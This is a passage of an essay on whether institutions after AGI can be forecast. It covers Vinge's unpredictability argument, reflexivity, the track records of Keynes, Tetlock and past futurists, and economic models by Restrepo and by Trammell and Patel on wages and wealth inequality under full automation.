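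The main argument that future institutions cannot be foreseen is an analogy. Vinge thought that life after the singularity would differ from the human past as radically as humans differ from the lower animals, and animals clearly can't predict human affairs. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* describes how the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to examine the idea in 1998 and received comments from thirteen. Hanson himself objected that a goldfish fails to understand people mainly because it can't think abstractly at all. Because people can think abstractly, they may be able to understand a good deal about minds much more capable than theirs.

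The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that if nobody could know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody would have a reason to try to make it go well, because they couldn't anticipate what their efforts would do. Philosophers raise a similar worry, called cluelessness, about the distant consequences of nearly any act. This consequence doesn't show that Vinge was wrong, but he didn't accept it. In his 1993 essay, he argued that people are free to set the initial conditions and so make things less harmful, though he admitted that the right nudge may not be clear.

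In the 1998 discussion, Vinge started from a weaker claim, that superhuman intelligence would make progress "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, found it hard to object much to that. But "less understandable" is a matter of degree, so this weaker claim does not show that any particular forecast is impossible.

### Expecting the stronger player to win

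The example of chess answers Vinge more directly. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. *Vingean uncertainty* grants that weaker players could not have predicted all of Deep Blue's moves, since they could then have played as well as it did by making those moves. But spectators could still expect it to win. The Arbital page *Vinge's Principle* explains that as people become more confident in a program's strength, they become surer of the final result but less sure of its next move.

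Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's moves in a chess game, a spectator gives every legal move a probability, for example 5% for each of twenty moves. Another player, RandomBlue, draws its moves at random from those probabilities. The spectator's beliefs about the next move are then the same for both players, but the spectator should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a surprising move, it has probably found something the spectator missed, whereas the same move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. The spectator's confidence in the result comes from knowing Deep Blue's goal and how good it is at achieving it.

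Someone who forecasts institutions has much less information. A chess program's goal is public, while researchers can't yet reliably tell what an AI system's goals are. An AI system that runs a bank, a factory and a lobbying firm also has many more options than a chess program. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* observes that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do in the game, but knows that it won't reach out and upset the pieces. And if several powerful AI systems have incompatible goals, knowing that they are powerful doesn't help the forecaster predict which will prevail, just as knowing Deep Blue's strength doesn't help predict the winner when it plays another Deep Blue.

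Even if we know an AI system's goal, we can make only abstract predictions about the result. If a superhuman AI system is trying to maximise a company's profits, and nothing comparable opposes it, we should expect high profits. We still won't know whether the company will have employees, a board of directors or an office. This is like knowing that White will win a chess game without knowing where the pieces will stand at the end.

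A forecaster can sometimes predict a little more even without knowing the goal. *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of a giant alien machine with superconducting cables inside. Someone who found it could guess that the cables carried electrical power efficiently without knowing what the power was for. AI systems with very different goals will likewise need electricity and computing power. If there are several systems, they will need some way to divide these resources, though it could be anything from an auction to a war.

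### What physics rules out

AI systems will have to obey the laws of physics, however intelligent they become. *Dos Capital* reprints an exchange between Hanson and Andrew Cote about how much this helps a forecaster. The exchange followed an essay by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel about wealth in a future where people might own galaxies. Cote objected to the assumption that technology would consist indefinitely of rockets, robots and Dyson swarms (vast fleets of solar collectors around a star). In his view, someone in 1850 could have predicted, just as wrongly, that any nation without huge coal reserves would be desperately poor two hundred years later.

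Hanson replied that we know much more than people did in 1850. More likely than not, the speed of light will remain a hard limit on travel and influence, thermodynamics will limit how much work anyone can do, and we already know roughly where the usable energy is.

The coal example gives Hanson some support. The imaginary forecaster would have been wrong about coal but right that a rich country needs a great deal of energy. Physicists had worked out the conservation of energy in the 1840s, so there were already good grounds for the second claim. Cote is right that physics is incomplete, but when physicists replace a theory, the new one usually agrees closely with the old one wherever people had tested it. A limit as well tested as the speed of light will therefore probably hold.

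We can't infer much about institutions from physical limits. Light could circle the earth in about a seventh of a second, so its speed hardly constrains any parliament on this planet. But a government that ruled a colony fifty light years away would have to wait a century for the reply to each order.

Mowshowitz's position shows that agreement about future technology can leave the future of society open. In *Dos Capital*, he agrees with Hanson about long-run technology, barring an unexpected discovery in physics. But he doubts that "wealth" and "consumption" will still mean anything familiar, and thinks it unwise to expect today's property rights to survive superintelligence. Forecasting society from physics requires further assumptions, such as the competitive pressures that Hanson relies on in *The Age of Em*, a book about a society of emulated human minds.

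### Forecasts that change the outcome

Forecasting the speed of light doesn't change it, but forecasting a parliament's future might change what the parliament does. Reflexivity is the effect of a forecast on the thing it forecasts. The argument from reflexivity goes:

1. People who read a forecast may act differently because of it.
2. What they do can change whether the predicted event happens.
3. The forecaster often can't tell how they will react.
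4. So a forecast can turn out wrong, or right, because someone published it.

Sarma and colleagues use Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years, to illustrate how a forecast can affect what it predicts. Gordon Moore later called the law more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because every chip company believed it would fall behind if it didn't keep to that pace. The industry's association used the law as a baseline in its planning documents. Forecasts of AGI may have a similar effect. Optimistic ones attract money and talent, which can bring AGI closer, while pessimistic ones may delay it by discouraging investment.

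A published forecast about society can be accurate even if people react to it. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a parliament will lose control of its budget to AI systems if nobody worries about it, and that publishing a probability *p* alarms people enough to lower the chance to 0.6 − 0.4*p*. Publishing 60% would lower the chance to 36%, making the forecast much too high, but publishing 43% would lower it to about 43%, making the forecast accurate. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that such a forecast exists as long as the public's reaction changes continuously with the forecast.

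A sudden reaction to a forecast can make it impossible to publish an accurate one. Suppose a parliament passes a safeguard only if the published probability is above 50%, and the safeguard reduces the risk from 60% to 10%. Publishing any figure above 50% lowers the risk to 10%, and publishing 50% or less leaves it at 60%, so no published figure can be correct. But the forecaster can publish two conditional forecasts, 60% without the safeguard and 10% with it, which will be correct whatever the parliament decides and more useful to it.

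Several forecasts can also be self-consistent. If companies build whatever they expect their rivals to build, either a forecast of fast progress or one of slow progress might come true once enough people believed it. In that case the forecaster is partly choosing the future, and accuracy is a poor measure of the forecast's quality.

Reflexivity therefore rules out few forecasts in principle. In practice, however, forecasters rarely know the reaction formula that these examples assume. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so they may all err in the same direction. But a forecast can change events only if it reaches people who can act on it, so a small play-money market on basic income is unlikely to affect any government's budget.

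### Looking back from an assumed future

*Proleptic Epistemology for Societal Impacts of AGI*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, claims that foresight has limits that no better method can remove. By foresight it means forecasting, scenario analysis, risk assessment and anticipatory governance. Its reasoning is roughly:

1. Foresight starts from the present and looks forward.
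2. From there, the existing conditions that make a great transformation possible seem ordinary, so researchers overlook them.
3. Better methods of foresight still look forward from the present.
4. So no better method will reveal those conditions.

The paper instead uses prolepsis, which means treating a future event as if it had already happened, to examine the present in hindsight. It applies this method to power structures, the need for human labour, popular sovereignty and political agency. According to the paper, these look like separate risks in advance, but in hindsight they are stages of a single trajectory in which governments stop needing the people they rule.

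Imagining future institutions can help people notice facts about present ones that seem too ordinary to mention. For example, most governments today need their citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, which gives them a reason to keep those citizens reasonably content. This dependence is easier to notice when one imagines a government without it.

But the claim about foresight is too strong. Looking back from an imagined future is better seen as another method of foresight than as a replacement for it. Planners already do something similar in a "premortem", where a team imagines that its project has failed and explains why, and in "backcasting", where they choose a future and work backwards from it.

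Looking back at the present from an imagined future gives results that depend on which future one assumes. Someone who imagines that citizens have become dispensable by 2060 will find early stages of that change today, while someone who imagines that citizens own most AI systems and vote on how to use them will find different early stages, such as pension funds that already own shares in AI companies. This exercise can't show which future is more likely. A claim that we are on one of these trajectories is a forecast and needs the same sort of evidence as any other forecast.

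### A specific limit and a closed subject

Some things are unpredictable, and we can explain why. In a pinball machine where every bounce multiplies any error about the ball's position by ten, an initial error of a nanometre grows to a centimetre after seven bounces. Measuring the position a thousand times more precisely would let us predict only three more bounces. This argument shows what nobody can predict, how far ahead the limit lies and where the error comes from. We can still predict that the ball will end up at the bottom of the table.

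None of the arguments above comes close to proving that nobody can predict anything about life after AGI. That is a different sort of claim, since it specifies no quantity, time horizon or source of error.

Forecasts can deserve low confidence without being impossible to make. Seb Krier, also quoted in *Dos Capital*, warns that futurists stack up assumptions and then lose sight of how fragile the structure is. If a prediction requires ten independent assumptions that are each 90% likely, the chance that they all hold is only about 35%. A forecaster can account for this by stating a lower probability.

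Writers who think much of the future is unpredictable can still want to study the possibilities. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on how AI might progress from AGI to artificial superintelligence, calls many of the social impacts highly unpredictable and, in the same passage, recommends thoroughly understanding the range of possibilities. The two positions are consistent because someone can describe several ways property might work without knowing how likely each one is.

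In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar proposes working within a "technological horizon", the range of possible worlds that we can understand reasonably well from what we now know about AI and the societies that will use it. He asks whether truly transformative AI lies within this horizon. The answer may vary between features of the same institution.

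### Form, function and constraint

A forecaster could ask about the exact form of courts, such as whether human judges will sit in panels of three. They could also ask about the function of courts, which is roughly to settle disputes without violence, or about broad constraints on any court, for instance that it needs energy to operate and can't send an order faster than light.

The arguments against foresight apply most strongly to an institution's exact form. A scientific discovery, a new legal concept or a superhuman designer could each change it, so the arguments of Popper, MacIntyre and Vinge all apply. The reflexivity argument applies too, because judges who read that AI will replace them may lobby for a law that protects their jobs. A forecaster can still estimate the chance that panels of three human judges will survive, since everybody knows what those are, but nobody can describe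 a replacement that depends on an idea no one has had yet.

MacIntyre's argument doesn't apply to the function of courts, because people can already describe settling disputes without violence. Popper's applies if a discovery could remove the need for that function. For example, AI agents might learn to prove to one another that they will keep their promises, and then have much less to fight about. Vinge's argument has force if AI systems run the courts and nobody knows the systems' goals. If we know that the systems lose by fighting, the chess reply supports expecting them to find some way to settle disputes. Reflexivity may matter more for function than for form, because far more people would act on a warning that disputes were about to turn violent than on one about the size of judicial panels. The proleptic argument is also most relevant to function, since courts may depend on ordinary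 facts that researchers overlook, such as a government's need for human police officers willing to enforce a ruling.

Forecasts based on broad physical constraints avoid nearly all of these objections. We already have the concepts, publishing the forecast doesn't change the constraints, and superhuman minds have to obey them too. Popper's argument applies only to the extent that physicists might discover that a supposed limit isn't real. But these constraints rule out very little, because a human jury, an AI judge and a warlord all need energy and none of them can communicate faster than light.

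## How past forecasts of institutions turned out

Some past forecasts of institutions are now old enough to check. In one of the most famous, *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, written at the start of the Great Depression, the economist John Maynard Keynes (1930) predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. He thought so little work would then be needed that people could share it out in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

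### Keynes on income and working hours

Keynes's income forecast has come true. Output per person is now between four and five times its 1930 level in Britain, and between five and six times in the United States. To make the forecast, Keynes only had to assume that industrial countries would keep growing at a rate they had already achieved, and compound it. Income quadruples in a century at 1.4% growth a year and increases eightfold at 2.1%.

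The forecast of a fifteen-hour working week has not come true so far, and it has four years left. A full-time worker in Britain worked about 47 hours a week in 1930 and works about 37 now, roughly a third of the drop the forecast requires.

One explanation is that most people didn't get their share of the gains. In *Labor's Paradise Lost* (2012), an article for Project Syndicate, Keynes's biographer Robert Skidelsky points out that hours stopped falling in the 1980s and the well-off have taken most of the productivity gains since then. This can explain only part of the gap, because ordinary workers shared in the growth of the decades before 1980 and were still nowhere near a fifteen-hour week. High earners, who could most easily afford to work less, also often work very long hours.

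Another explanation is that people kept wanting more. Pecchi and Piga's *Revisiting Keynes* summarises the forecast as assuming that people would lose the desire to consume for the sake of consumption. Keynes knew that some wants are relative, such as wanting a bigger house than the neighbours have, and growth cannot satisfy those wants for everyone. Higher productivity also makes leisure more expensive, because a worker who earns five times as much per hour gives up five times as much pay for each hour off.

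People also took some of their leisure as longer schooling, paid holidays and retirement, which weekly hours don't measure. The amount varies a lot, even between rich countries. German workers average about 1,340 hours a year and American workers about 1,800, and much of that difference is probably due to holiday laws, unions, taxes and the amount of part-time work. So a forecaster can't predict how much people will work just from how much their country can produce. Many predictions about life after AGI make the same inference that Keynes did, from machines that can produce plenty to people who no longer work. The inference is safer if employers have no use for human workers at all, which was never true in Keynes's century.

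### Nuclear weapons and borders

Keynes's two forecasts are very little evidence. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has collected more systematic evidence. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored predictions that Tetlock had gathered from 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997.

Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a border would move or a region would secede. Fifteen of the 47 forecasters counted as specialists on nuclear weapons, and nine of the 1997 group counted as specialists on borders and secession. The others were highly educated generalists. The last of the 25-year periods ended in 2022.

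The average Brier scores, where lower is better, were as follows:

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons** | | | |
| Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Always predicting no change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| **Borders and secession** | | | |
| Specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Always predicting no change | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

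Specialists were better than generalists at forecasting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at forecasting border changes. Over 25 years, the nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the cases where a country acquired nuclear weapons and 9% to the cases where it didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for the generalists. On borders, the specialists gave 37% to the changes that happened, slightly worse than the generalists' 41%.

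These results are better than Tetlock expected. In his 2015 book *Superforecasting*, he wrote that there was no evidence that anyone could forecast geopolitics ten years ahead, apart from very obvious things and lucky hits. Now there is some evidence, but it is thin. Only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, became nuclear powers, and the researchers deliberately picked things that change slowly to give the forecasters a chance. Tetlock and colleagues attribute whatever predictability they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

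In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply to commentators, Tetlock and colleagues take up the political scientist Daniel Treisman's suggestion for why expertise helped in only one of the two subjects. On this account, experts have an advantage when events have causes regular enough to learn, but not so regular that everyone already knows them. Building a bomb requires particular materials, skills and motives, and a specialist can check which countries have them. Borders move for many different local reasons, and hardly anyone is an expert on both Sri Lanka and Quebec. The explanation fits the results, but the researchers adopted it after seeing them, so it needs a test on new questions.

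If Treisman is right, a forecaster should ask whether the causes of institutional change after AGI will be regular and whether anyone has had a chance to learn them. Some may be regular, such as firms replacing workers with cheaper machines. But no country has gone through AGI yet, so nobody has been able to learn from past cases which countries are likely to keep their parliaments.

Conditional forecasts are harder to learn from. Poast's *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes* discusses the political scientist John Mearsheimer's 1990 prediction that Europe would return to war and instability. Mearsheimer said in a footnote that he was assuming NATO would end, but it expanded instead. Poast concludes that the forecast was quite accurate. It seems more correct to call it untested, because nobody knows what would have happened if NATO had dissolved.

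### The quarrel over futurists

Futurists make much bolder predictions than Tetlock's forecasters did. *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each prediction on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?"

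About 45% of the predictions came true in time. The best-rated included the pervasive use of computers in business, and the worst included human hibernation for months or years. About 80% of the predictions in computing and communications were correct. The economist John Kay had noticed the same pattern in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998). He wrote that anyone who projected the 1966 pace of change forward would have expected far too much in materials, transport, drugs and lifestyles, and too little only in electronics.

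Whether 45% is a good score depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. They also gave a second list of "less likely" innovations, with odds equivalent to probabilities between 17% and 83%. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, infers that they gave each item on the main list a probability above 83%, which would make them hugely overconfident. He adds that nobody asked other experts about the same list in 1967, so we can't tell whether Kahn and Wiener did better than another informed person would have.

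In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, judged that futurists had done reasonably well. He had the consultancy Arb Research score predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The predictions came only from the writers' non-fiction, and most were about events 30 or more years ahead. Asimov was right 44% of the time, Clarke 47% and Heinlein 32%, excluding ambiguous cases and near misses. Asimov got 10 difficult predictions right and 11 wrong, which Karnofsky found impressive, while Heinlein got 1 right and 16 wrong.

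The programmer Dan Luu scored a different set of people, taken from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and reached a much less favorable conclusion. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was right 7% of the time, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Several others made predictions too vague to score. Luu's figure for Kurzweil comes from scoring a list of predictions on Wikipedia that an associate of Kurzweil had cited when crediting him with 86% accuracy.

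Karnofsky and Luu disagree partly about whose predictions to count, since science fiction writers and professional futurists may differ in skill, but more about what counts as being right. Luu scores predictions exactly as written, so a near miss counts as wrong. Volunteers rated 105 predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2019. Karnofsky groups "weakly true" with "true" and finds that false predictions outnumbered true ones by almost three to one. Luu averages the ratings for each prediction and finds that only three of the 105 round to "true".

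Even a single prediction can be hard to score. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. Arb marked this as incorrect, and a reader of Karnofsky's post objected. Yuri Gagarin orbited the earth in 1961, so Heinlein was right if "space travel" means somebody going to space, but wrong if it means ordinary people being able to buy a ticket.

Luu's strict scores are the better guide for someone relying on a particular prediction, such as that a country will have a universal basic income by 2045, while Karnofsky's looser scores are a fairer test of whether futurists had any idea where things were heading. Neither measures a forecaster's skill unless we also know how hard the predictions were. The economist Bryan Caplan reports having won all 23 of his bets, which Luu attributes mainly to betting against people who expected something extreme. That record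 shows good judgement, but the same strategy would rarely predict a big change before it was nearly certain.

### How little anyone can score

In a review of long-range forecasting for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Luke Muehlhauser looked for a larger sample of forecasts and found that most old ones are hard to use. Many are too vague to judge. Others are precise but hard to check, because the information is secret or unreliable, or because the agency that collected it has stopped doing so.

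Forecasts of simple quantities are the easiest to score. Muehlhauser quotes a 1980 forecast that the world's population would be 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion. The forecast was close partly because most of the people who would be alive in 2000 had already been born, and birth rates change fairly slowly.

Karnofsky cites two more studies from the review, which found old forecasts to be 76% and 37% accurate overall. We can't say which group of forecasters did better without knowing how hard their forecasts were.

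### Technology, quantities and institutions

Most of the scored evidence is about technology. All 100 of Kahn and Wiener's predictions were technical, and Arb dropped any prediction that had nothing to do with technology. But Arb did separate predictions about what a technology would be able to do from predictions about how it would interact with the economy or culture. Karnofsky reports the first group and the total, so one can get the second group by subtraction:

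| | What technology can do | Its interaction with the economy or culture |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 right (73%) | 12 of 37 right (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 right (51%) | 44 of 110 right (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 right (41%) | 5 of 26 right (19%) |
| All three | 110 of 216 right (51%) | 61 of 173 right (35%) |

All three writers did worse when their predictions involved society. The social predictions may have been bolder, and three writers are a small sample, but the pattern fits what others have noticed. *Futurism's Track Record*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives its author's impression, from reading many old predictions, that futurists were fairly good at seeing what would become feasible, too optimistic about when, and poor at predicting the long-term social consequences.

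Forecasts of how a technology will change institutions can fail because people don't want to use the technology, or because they fit it into the institutions they already have. In 1998 Kay observed that automated grocery and department stores were already feasible, but that shoppers didn't want them. In *Future Shock* (1970), the writer Alvin Toffler predicted that sometime between 1995 and 2020 companies and governments would replace their bureaucracies with "adhocracies", which would have no top-down command. He reasoned that everything would be moving too fast for a chain of command. Luu replies that some companies did loosen their hierarchies, but that many used new technology to watch their employees more closely than ever.

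Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward* (1888), set in the year 2000, got some things right and others wrong. National Journal's *False Prophets* (1999) calls Bellamy prescient about credit cards and shopping malls, but says he "saw the future as he wished it to be". The novel wrongly predicted that the American state would own all industry and that citizens would serve in an "industrial army" until they were 45.

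Toffler, Bellamy and Keynes all expected too much institutional change. The physicist Gerard O'Neill thought most futurists had overestimated social and political change and underestimated technology. Forecasters cannot treat this as a general rule and correct for it, because Tetlock's forecasters expected too little change in borders. The average probability they gave to a change was about three percentage points too low over both 5 and 25 years. Famous books may also be a misleading sample, because few people would have bought a book that predicted the survival of existing institutions such as Congress and the limited company.

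The border questions come closest to a scored test of institutional forecasting, because a state's control of its territory is a set of enforced rules. But forecasters only had to predict whether a familiar kind of border would move. None of the scored studies tests whether people can predict a new kind of institution.

### Which past cases resemble AGI

None of these forecasts covered a period with a change as large as the one transformative AI would, by definition, bring. To apply their results to institutions after transformative AI, a forecaster has to decide which past cases are similar enough. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. The same event belongs to many groups, and its probability seems to depend on which group the forecaster picks.

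Even in ordinary forecasts, the rate of change depends on which countries are counted. In Tetlock's study, 5 of the 42 nuclear questions (12%) ended in a change over 25 years. If he had asked about every country in the world, including Fiji and Iceland, the rate would have been below 2%.

For a parliament after AGI, the possible reference classes differ much more. In rich democracies since 1945, parliaments have almost never lost control of the budget, which suggests they will probably keep it. In the century after Britain began to industrialise, Parliament and private property survived, but the vote spread from a small minority to a majority of men, and slavery became illegal throughout the empire. This suggests institutions keep their names while their membership and rules change a great deal. After people took up farming, they developed states, taxes and written law, which no hunter-gatherer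 had seen. If AGI is more like farming, the history of parliaments since 1945 is nearly irrelevant.

It is reasonable to trust forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do more than forecasts of how they will affect government. AI is a computing technology, and Kahn and Wiener's most accurate forecasts were about computing. AI's effect on parliaments is a social consequence of technology, which forecasters have predicted badly.

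Past results should probably carry some weight. Tetlock and colleagues argue that ignoring them completely would require certainty that a break with the past had made them worthless. Some forecasts have also held up despite large shocks, as Keynes's income forecast did through a world war. The specialists Tetlock asked in 1988 gave India a 75% chance of declaring itself a nuclear power within 25 years, and India did so in 1998, although the Soviet Union had collapsed in the meantime. Some errors also come from the forecasters rather than the period they live in, so if people in 1967 were far too sure of their predictions, people today may be too, whatever AI does.

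The argument against relying on this record is that the old forecasts succeeded because institutions change slowly. Slow change is easy to predict as long as its causes remain in place, but AGI might remove some of them. For example, governments have long needed their citizens' work and taxes, and AGI might end that need. If it did, a long history of stability would be weak evidence that the stability will continue.

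Scores also cover only the questions that somebody thought to ask. Tetlock's 1988 list of countries that might acquire nuclear weapons did not include Ukraine or Kazakhstan, because they were not yet independent. Three years later both were independent and had Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory, but no forecaster lost points for missing this.

Finally, the forecasters who score best in quiet times may do worst when something unprecedented happens, because their scores partly reflect an expectation that times would stay quiet. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear war within ten years at 5%, and the generalists put it at 13%. There was no war, so the specialists scored better. If there had been one, Tetlock and colleagues calculate that the specialists' average Brier score on nuclear war, where lower is better, would have been 0.85, against 0.73 for the generalists.

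A forecaster can give the past partial weight. Suppose someone thinks that, if history is a good guide, a certain parliament has a 90% chance of still controlling the budget 25 years after AGI. If history is no guide, they have no idea and say 50%. If they think there is a 60% chance that history is a good guide, their overall forecast should be 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50%, or 74%. They can estimate the 90% by counting past cases, but not the 60%, and changing the 60% to 20% would lower the forecast to 58%.

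## What economic models deduce, and what they assume

Where history is a poor guide, forecasters can turn to economic models. Economists make assumptions about what people, firms and machines can do, then deduce what would happen. Even a valid deduction supports a forecast only as far as its assumptions are likely to hold.

### What a replaceable worker earns

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) worked out what would happen to wages if computers could do every kind of valuable work. Restrepo is an economist at Yale and sits on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic. The model assumes AGI, which Restrepo defines as knowing how to do all economically valuable work with computing power, even where doing so would cost too much to be practical. It also assumes that the economy's total computing power, or compute, grows without limit.

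For each kind of work, the model uses a simple formula:

work done = hours of human work + (compute used ÷ α)

Here α is the amount of compute that replaces one hour of human work. AGI means that α is finite for every job, though it may be enormous. Restrepo thinks this is true even of therapy, because an AI system that knew a patient perfectly, never tired and was always available could make up for its lack of a human touch. He therefore treats therapy as a job with a high but finite α.

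Restrepo calls a kind of work a bottleneck if the economy can't grow indefinitely unless someone does ever more of that work or its price rises without limit. Likely examples are producing energy, delivering goods, scientific research and national defence. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while the amount of it stays fixed and its price stays below some limit. Restrepo suggests crafts, hospitality, the work of judges and academic economics as examples.

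In this model, computers end up doing some of every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose at first computers generate all the electricity and people make all the deliveries. As compute grows, electricity becomes plentiful but the number of people making deliveries stays the same, so an extra delivery becomes more and more valuable relative to an extra unit of electricity. Eventually it is worth using compute for deliveries too, however much compute each one requires.

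This is consistent with the principle of comparative advantage, by which two countries gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can concentrate on what it does relatively well. The principle doesn't require both countries to specialise completely. If one is far larger and keeps growing, it will produce some of everything.

Once computers do all the bottleneck work, the price of compute determines wages. Suppose one more unit of compute adds $2 an hour to output, and replacing a delivery driver takes 15 units. Hiring a driver frees those 15 units for other uses, which is worth $30 an hour. Firms won't pay a driver more than that, since they could use compute instead, and competition stops them from paying less. In general, the wage is A × α, where A is the output from one more unit of compute and α is the number of units needed to replace the worker. People who do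 supplementary work that firms have not automated earn less than it would cost to replace them, because otherwise firms would automate that work too.

Labour's share of income goes to zero because compute keeps growing and the number of workers doesn't. This can happen even while a driver's wage stays at $30 an hour. If C is the compute needed to replace every worker and Q is the compute that exists, the labour share can't exceed C ÷ (Q + C). That limit is 50% when Q equals C, and 1% when Q is 99 times as large as C.

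The model doesn't include a date for any of this. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10<sup>16</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10<sup>21</sup>. If replacing a person takes as much compute as a brain, replacing eight billion people would take between 80,000 and 8 million times as much compute as the world has. By his figures, compute grew about a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007 and has grown about a thousandfold again since. If compute grows a thousandfold every twenty years, the upper limit on the labour share would take roughly 33 to 46 years to fall to a half. Better algorithms or faster growth could make that happen much sooner, but even if the labour share converges to zero, most income could still go to workers for several decades.

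Restrepo also deduces that workers as a group will earn at least as much as they did before AGI. If they earned less, some of them could move to a zone without AI and produce what they did before, so firms in a competitive market would have to pay them at least that much to stay. The argument works only if compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. As Restrepo points out, people in the zone would also need things like land, and AI firms might outbid them for it. He replies that wages and rents together would still rise, and that "we" own the land just as we own our labour, but workers who own no land could still be worse off because the rents would go to others.

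Some workers can also lose heavily even when total wages rise. If compute is scarce, firms automate each job gradually and people have time to move to other work. But if firms have plenty of compute and are waiting for the right algorithm, wages can drop suddenly when it arrives, and they always do when computers learn the last job that suits a worker's skills.

Restrepo's model doesn't produce a runaway explosion of growth, but this reassuring result follows almost directly from how Restrepo set it up. When computers also do the science, output grows 1 + 1/β times as fast as compute, where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If compute grows 20% a year and β is 2, output grows 30% a year. But the model takes the growth of compute as given, so the extra output can't go into building computers faster. A model that allowed this might well produce an explosion, so Restrepo's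 result is little evidence against one.

### Why inequality might stop correcting itself

In Restrepo's model, income moves from workers to the owners of compute, but the model does not determine who those owners will be. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) addresses that question. It starts from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow from generation to generation, because the rich save more and earn higher returns, until something like a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts the process.

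Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, because capital needed labour. Extra hammers, for example, are of little use without extra workers to use them. When the rich accumulated more capital, each unit of it earned less and workers became more valuable, so this source of inequality corrected itself.

Economists call capital and labour gross complements if adding capital lowers capital's share of income, and gross substitutes if it raises that share. Suppose an economy has $1,000 of capital that earns 5% a year, or $50, and workers earn $150, so capital's share is 25%. Then the capital stock doubles. If capital and labour are gross complements, the return might fall to 2% and wages rise to $190, so capital earns $40 and its share falls to 17%. If they are gross substitutes, the return might fall only to 4% and wages rise to $165, so capital earns $80 and its share rises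 to 33%.

There is good evidence that capital and labour have been complements. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. But all those estimates concern machines that needed people somewhere in the process. If robots can build, run and repair other robots, a shortage of workers no longer makes each additional robot less useful. Capital and labour then become gross substitutes, and Piketty's argument applies.

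Even then, inequality would level off if everyone

1. faced the same tax rate,
2. suffered no shocks to their wealth,
3. saved the same share of their income, and
4. earned the same return.

Everyone's wealth would then grow at the same rate, so nobody's share would change. But inequality would level off very high, because nearly all income would come from capital, which people own very unequally. The richest 1% of Americans hold 54% of the publicly traded shares that households own. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has all of it. Trammell and Patel suggest it might settle at about 0.95. The current figure for American incomes before redistribution is 0.42, and the highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

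They don't expect the last two conditions to hold. The rich have usually saved more than other people, and they can buy into private companies that ordinary savers can't. Such companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% to 19% since 2000. Without heavy redistribution, then, inequality would keep growing.

### How long the process takes

Differences in saving work slowly. Suppose everybody earns 10% a year on their capital. Group A saves half of that income, so its wealth grows 5% a year, while group B saves 40% of it, so its wealth grows 4% a year. Group A starts with 10% of all wealth and group B with 90%. To draw level, A has to grow ninefold relative to B, which takes *t* years, where

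(1.05 ÷ 1.04)<sup>*t*</sup> = 9.

The answer is about 230 years. After another 230, group A owns 90% of everything.

The calculation depends on no shocks occurring for more than two centuries. If there is a 1% chance each year of a revolution, a conquest or a law that wipes out existing fortunes, the chance that property survives 230 years is 0.99<sup>230</sup>, or about 10%. If the yearly risk is 0.1%, the chance is 79%. Even for ordinary times, it is hard to know which yearly risk is closer to the truth. In the twentieth century, communist governments took over most private industry in Russia, China and Cuba, while most owners in Britain and the United States kept theirs.

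Faster growth would help Trammell and Patel's case. They expect returns in a fully automated economy to be many times higher than 5%. If group A's wealth grew 30% a year and group B's grew 25%, A would catch up after 56 years. At a 1% yearly risk of loss, property would have a 57% chance of surviving that long. But decades of such fast growth would probably also be decades of political upheaval, so 1% might be too low.

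### How far the labour share would fall

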